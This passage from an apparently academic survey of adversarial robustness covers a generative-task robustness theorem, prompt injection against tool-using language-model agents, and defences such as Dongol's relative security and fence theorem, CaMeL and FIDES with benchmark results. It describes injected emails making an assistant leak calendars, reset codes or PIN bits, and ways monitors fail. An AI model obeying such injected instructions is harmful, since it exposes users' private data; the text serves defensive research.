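In classification, two different labels can't both be right, and the proof relies on this. In a generative task, the model and the mixture may give different valid answers, so a disagreement doesn't reveal an error. Gluch and colleagues built a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the difference in budgets is slightly less than quadratic.

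Each question in this task is the result of the first ℓ steps of a long calculation, with a short proof that the result is correct. A valid answer is the result at least √ℓ steps further on, again with a proof. Doing parts of the calculation in parallel cannot speed it up much. Half of the natural questions are encrypted, which hides ℓ from the model. In natural questions ℓ is small, so a model can answer them with later results that the defender stored during training.

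To attack a published model, the attacker feeds each answer back to it as the next question. Starting from ℓ = 1, the attacker can reach a million steps in about 2,000 rounds. If the defender couldn't have computed that many steps in training, the model must fail in at least one round. The attacker finds a question on which the model fails, encrypts it, and submits it. An efficient defender can't tell it apart from any other encrypted question.

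An active defence can answer the attacker's question by continuing the calculation for √ℓ steps from the stage in question, which is only 1,000 steps when ℓ is a million. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, lets the defender do this without the key. The attacker can't ask about a stage they had no means of reaching, so √ℓ stays within the number of steps the defender can run. This also rules out a transferable attack, because a defender who only continues the calculation would withstand it.

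Gluch and colleagues take this as formal evidence that extra computation while answering can improve robustness, and they cite experiments in which language models that reasoned for longer resisted more attacks. The theorem shows that this is possible, but it is weak evidence about those models, because its active defence ignores the trained model and calculates the answer separately, while a language model that reasons for longer relies on what it learned in training. It's unknown whether generative tasks always have an attack or a defence when the budgets differ by more, or whether classification tasks can lack both when the budgets differ by less.

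### Scoring the game for a real classifier

These definitions state who the attacker is, what counts as winning and how much computation the attacker may use. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, for example, one could claim that no attacker who changes at most 50 bytes and uses at most 10¹⁵ operations gets a file past a detector more than 25% of the time. A single attack that stayed within those limits and succeeded more often would refute the claim.

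Testing can't prove that a model is secure, because a test covers only the attacks tried. Certificates can limit the attacker's chance of winning, but they usually allow for attackers with unlimited computing power, so they may be too pessimistic. Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates that hold only against attackers with limited computing power, which might cover larger changes to the input.

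Deciding whether the attacker has won also requires knowing the correct answer. Garg and colleagues use the original input's label, which works only if no permitted change alters the correct label. Gluch and colleagues allow any input, so they need an oracle that is right about every input. Their proofs require only that such an oracle exists, but a company playing the game would have to consult it. In the encryption example, the company would need the secret key to do this. For malware, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it does harm, so the company might not know whether the attacker had won.

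In the tasks where the attacker's limited computing power protects the defender, Garg and colleagues put the signatures into the data themselves. They defend this on the grounds that nobody had previously proved that such limits could help at all. They also point out that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, so finding a harmful alteration may be hard in more natural tasks too. Attackers haven't found it hard so far, though. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack usually needed less than 100 seconds to disguise an Android app from a hardened detector.

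Finally, many of these guarantees are asymptotic. They describe what happens as n grows, so for any particular n an "efficient" attack may be quick or too slow to be practical. Cryptographers have the same difficulty, but they can respond to a faster attack by choosing a longer key. In a classification task, n is the length of the input, and a mail provider, for example, can't require people to write longer emails to make its filter more secure.

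## Language-model agents: security measured against a reference agent

Every definition so far requires something of the classifier, such as a low adversarial risk or a label that stays the same when the input changes slightly. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a calendar and a web browser, which it uses to carry out a user's request. Researchers who secure these agents increasingly assume that an attacker can fool the model, and instead try to prove that the system around it limits the damage.

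In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in text that the agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. As in other evasion attacks, the attacker manipulates the input at test time and leaves the training data untouched. Unlike someone evading a detector, who wants a wrong label for their own file, this attacker wants to use the access that the user gave the agent, for example to obtain private data. The harm also comes in a separate step, when the agent calls a tool, and ordinary software can block that call.

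### Guarantees about the model and about the system

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages, or mark such text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. These model-level defences work only when the model behaves as intended. System-level defences put ordinary software between the model and its tools.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using the trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends. In a conventional computer, these parts behave predictably. If one of them is a language model, the security guarantee holds only with some probability, and an attacker can search for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate check gets wrong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty,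 Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

A program that blocks all outgoing email blocks the hundredth attempt as reliably as the first. But it also blocks the email the user asked for, so designers need a rule for which tool calls to allow.

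### Noninterference and the calendar assistant

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a strict rule, noninterference, in 1982. It requires that what an observer sees does not depend on secret inputs. If Obs(s, p) is what the observer sees when the secret inputs are s and the public inputs are p, then

Obs(s, p) = Obs(s′, p)

for all secrets s and s′ and every public input p. For an agent, s is the user's data, p includes the attacker's emails, and the observer is the attacker. Like differential privacy, the rule compares a system with itself, so nobody has to supply a correct answer.

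Suppose a user authorises a calendar assistant to answer meeting requests with the times when the user is free. An outsider who emails to ask for a meeting will get a different reply if the user is free on Tuesday than if the user is free on Thursday. The reply depends on secret information in the calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is doing what the user authorised. To comply, it would have to send the same reply whatever the calendar contained.

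The usual remedy is declassification, which allows exceptions through a release policy. Here the policy might let anyone who asks for a meeting learn when the user is free. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification* (2009), classify such policies partly by what information a system releases, who releases it and where in the system this happens.

Someone has to write a policy for each task, which is hard when an agent's tasks keep changing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarise it. Only the first task needs permission to write in the comment box, and nobody knows either policy until the user types the request. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) decided against giving their agent a general way to declassify data because they think declassification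 depends too much on the situation. Their agent instead asks the user to approve individual calls.

### A reference agent that never follows injected instructions

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) derives the release policy from the task instead of requiring a separately written one. The approach applies to agents that plan before they act. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. A monitor then allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted text.

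The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor as the agent being evaluated, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. Whatever the reference agent discloses is part of the task. An agent is relatively secure if each of its leaks also occurs in the reference agent.

An agent leaks a pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) if the attacker can give it the same input in two runs, one with each secret, and see different things. The real agent may leak a pair only if the reference agent also leaks it in two runs that start with the same memory and trusted data as the real runs. The attacker's input must be the same in both reference runs, but it can differ from the input that the real agent received.

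In Dongol's "Meeting Reply" example, the attacker's email tells the calendar assistant to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and the assistant does. The reference agent would ignore this email, but it would send the same calendar in response to a real meeting request. The attacker therefore learns nothing new from the injection, and the assistant is relatively secure. In "Reset Code", the assistant also has access to a private reset code, and the injection tells it to include the code in its reply. No email can make the reference agent send the code, so this assistant is not relatively secure.

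Because the reference agent may be given a different input, the definition can accept an agent that reveals more than its task requires. Suppose an agent's task is to tell callers whether a four-digit PIN is correct, and an injection makes it reveal the whole PIN. For any two PINs, say 1234 and 9876, a caller could tell them apart by asking the reference agent about 1234. The definition therefore accepts the agent, although an honest caller would learn only whether one guess was right. Dongol gives a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the choice of input for the reference agent cannot depend on the secrets. This version rejects the PIN agent and still accepts Meeting Reply.

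The idea comes from work on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed and can expose secrets by doing so. *Triosecuris* (2026), a defence against attacks that exploit this, similarly aims to ensure that a protected program leaks no more under speculation than the original leaks when run in order.

### What the attacker sees, controls and injects

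Each verdict depends on a threat model with three axes.

| Axis | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Observation | The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach them; or also when each step happens; or also which calls the monitor refuses |
| Control of the model | The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it follows them. A verdict may cover one such behaviour, a class of them or all of them |
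| Injection | An injected instruction causes a single tool call; or runs a whole program; or corrupts an answer from a model that has no tools |

Whether an agent counts as secure can depend on what the attacker can observe. Suppose the user must approve the exact text of each reply before it goes out, and an injection tries to send a secret instead. The monitor blocks the secret unless it matches the approved text. If it matches, the approved reply goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, but one who measures their timing can learn whether the secret equals the reply. If the user had approved sending one email without approving its text, the injection could have used that approval to send the secret.

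Marking untrusted text doesn't help under this threat model. Since the attacker chooses how the model reacts, Dongol can assume a model that reacts to marked text exactly as another model would react to the same text unmarked. The agent is then secure only if we also assume that the model treats marked text as untrusted, which is what the defender hoped to establish.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure under these conditions:

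- The fence covers every tool that an injection can call, and the agent never gets those tools back.
- Each injection causes a single call.
- The model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so their timing doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that go through, but not their timing or the refused calls.

The proof runs the two agents side by side on the same inputs.

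1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instructions to follow, so the agents behave identically.
2. At that read, the monitor withdraws the same tools from both.
3. If the real agent later makes an injected call, the monitor denies it. The call changes neither the agent's memory nor its place in the plan, so the reference agent can simply wait.
4. Both agents take every other step from the plan, with the same result.

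The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both agents, so the real agent leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't also leak. Nobody has to identify hostile emails, because the fence treats all untrusted text the same way.

A plan has to withdraw the agent's tool for sending email before the agent reads an email. If the agent reads an email and then an account number while it still has the tool, an injection in the email can make it send the account number. Withdrawing the tool between the two reads is still too late, because the agent may remember private data from an earlier session.

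For an agent that runs in an endless loop, the theorem also requires that the model can't follow injections forever. Such an agent can get its tools back at the start of each session, provided the new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text. An agent with long-term memory can break this condition by loading an old injection into a new session. Dongol fixes this by treating the memory as untrusted, so the agent loses its tools again when it loads the memory.

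The plan can't use the withdrawn tools either. The calendar assistant has to send its reply after reading the request, so withdrawing the email tool would make it useless. The theorem therefore doesn't extend Meeting Reply's favourable verdict beyond the one injection that Dongol modelled.

### Twenty-five agents and a machine-checked proof

Dongol evaluates 25 small agents, each built to isolate one question about a defence. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on assumptions such as whether the attacker can see refused calls. Eight of the ten secure verdicts cover only the injections in the example, although the fence theorem gives more general results for two of those eight designs. These agents test the definition, so the counts are not an estimate of how many real agents are secure.

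The theorems and verdicts are all written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and take up about 31,600 lines. The AI models Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 helped produce the theorems and proofs. Isabelle then checked each step of every proof, and people compared the paper's definitions and theorems with their formal versions.

The check shows that the theorems follow from the definitions. An engineer still has to make sure that a real agent fits the definitions, for example that no tool call can bypass the monitor and that displaying a reply doesn't load an image from the attacker's server.

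### CaMeL and FIDES

Two earlier systems, CaMeL and FIDES, also enforce rules about where information may go, but they use fixed policies instead of a comparison with a reference agent. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. A second, quarantined model can read untrusted text and answer questions about it, but has no tools.

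*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. One policy allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. Another lets the agent send data only if every recipient may read it. Microsoft now offers FIDES as part of its Agent Framework.

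If a user asks FIDES to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planning model handles the emails as named variables, without receiving their text. It passes them to a quarantined model to summarise and sends the result. An injection in an email can't add a recipient or another tool call, but it can still make the summary empty or false unless a stricter policy also requires the message's contents to be trusted.

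Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, so FIDES instead enforces explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from flowing directly into public places but allows an attacker to infer something about it from which tools the agent calls. In Dongol's example of such a leak, an agent sends the attacker either 1 or 0, depending on an answer from a quarantined model that has read private notes. Both numbers are public, so the messages pass the check, but an attacker who corrupts the answer can learn one bit of the notes from which number arrives. Dongol doesn't model CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to prevent this.

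On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 attacks that really succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With the policies on, no attack violated them. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
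| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of the loss is unavoidable under these policies. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies prevent when the file is untrusted.

CaMeL reportedly reduced task completion by less. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. But they used a strong model, OpenAI's o3. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Without attacks, it completed an average of 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the undefended agents.

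Most of the lost tasks seem to fail because of the programs that the models have to write. With one model, 68% of runs ended without a working program. These programs are hard to write because the model must decide how to process a tool's results before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output format.

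Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to system-level defences, because many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action. When they counted only tasks completed without approval, an ordinary agent using the o3-mini model completed 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. An improved version that plans around the policies reached 59.1%. This seems a reasonable measure for products that do ask for approval, and it suggests that the defence saves users' time.

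### What relative security leaves out

Relative security covers only leaks. An injection that makes an agent delete the user's files or pay a stranger's invoice does not violate it if no secret is revealed. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) applies the same model of agents to integrity. Most of the agents it finds insecure make an injected call that the monitor allows but the reference agent could never make.

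Dongol also excludes side channels, through which information escapes by means other than the agent's messages, and tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The exclusion of agents without a fixed plan probably matters most in practice. Many agents choose each call after reading the previous result, as FIDES does, so there is no plan for a reference agent to follow.

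An agent that does nothing counts as secure under this definition. If the monitor denies every call, the real agent leaks nothing, so the reference agent has no leak to match. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' tests, no attack got past CaMeL on one model, but that model completed fewer than 10% of its tasks. Users therefore need to test separately whether the agent is useful.

Stricter monitoring can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the task is to email a confidential report to an outsider, and the outsider uses an injection to get the same report through a web request. The agent is secure because the reference agent discloses the report anyway. If the monitor then blocks email but not web requests, the reference agent discloses nothing, while the injected web request still discloses the report, so the agent is now insecure.

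### Why this doesn't rescue a malware detector

A mail provider might hope to protect its malware detector in the same way, by assuming that attackers can fool it and securing the system around it. Suppose an agent's plan is to read an attachment, run the detector on it, and open it if the detector classifies it as harmless. In Dongol's basic model, the detector's answer is a fixed function of what the agent has read, and that function is part of the plan. If a malware author rearranges a file until the detector classifies it as harmless, the reference agent gets the same answer and opens the file too, so the comparison would treat a successful evasion as part of the task.

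If the provider instead compared its detector with a reference that is always right, someone would have to supply the correct label for every altered file. The reference agent avoids this problem because we don't have to decide whether an email is hostile to say what an agent would do if it ignored the email's instructions.

The user's request determines what an agent should do, so a monitor can stop an email from adding tool calls and still leave the agent some useful work. The same restriction doesn't help a detector, because its verdict has to depend on the file. Otherwise, every file would get the same verdict.

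Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. In their example, the agent checks whether an email asks for a meeting, and a wrong answer might add an unwanted event to the calendar. But a detector's entire output is one bit, so controlling that bit is enough for an attack on the detector to succeed.

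The provider can reduce how much depends on that bit. If it opened every attachment in an isolated environment, regardless of the detector's label, a wrong label would do less harm, and security would depend mainly on the isolation. That works for a document the user only wants to read, but not for a program that needs access to the user's files, or for spam, which does its harm once it reaches the inbox.
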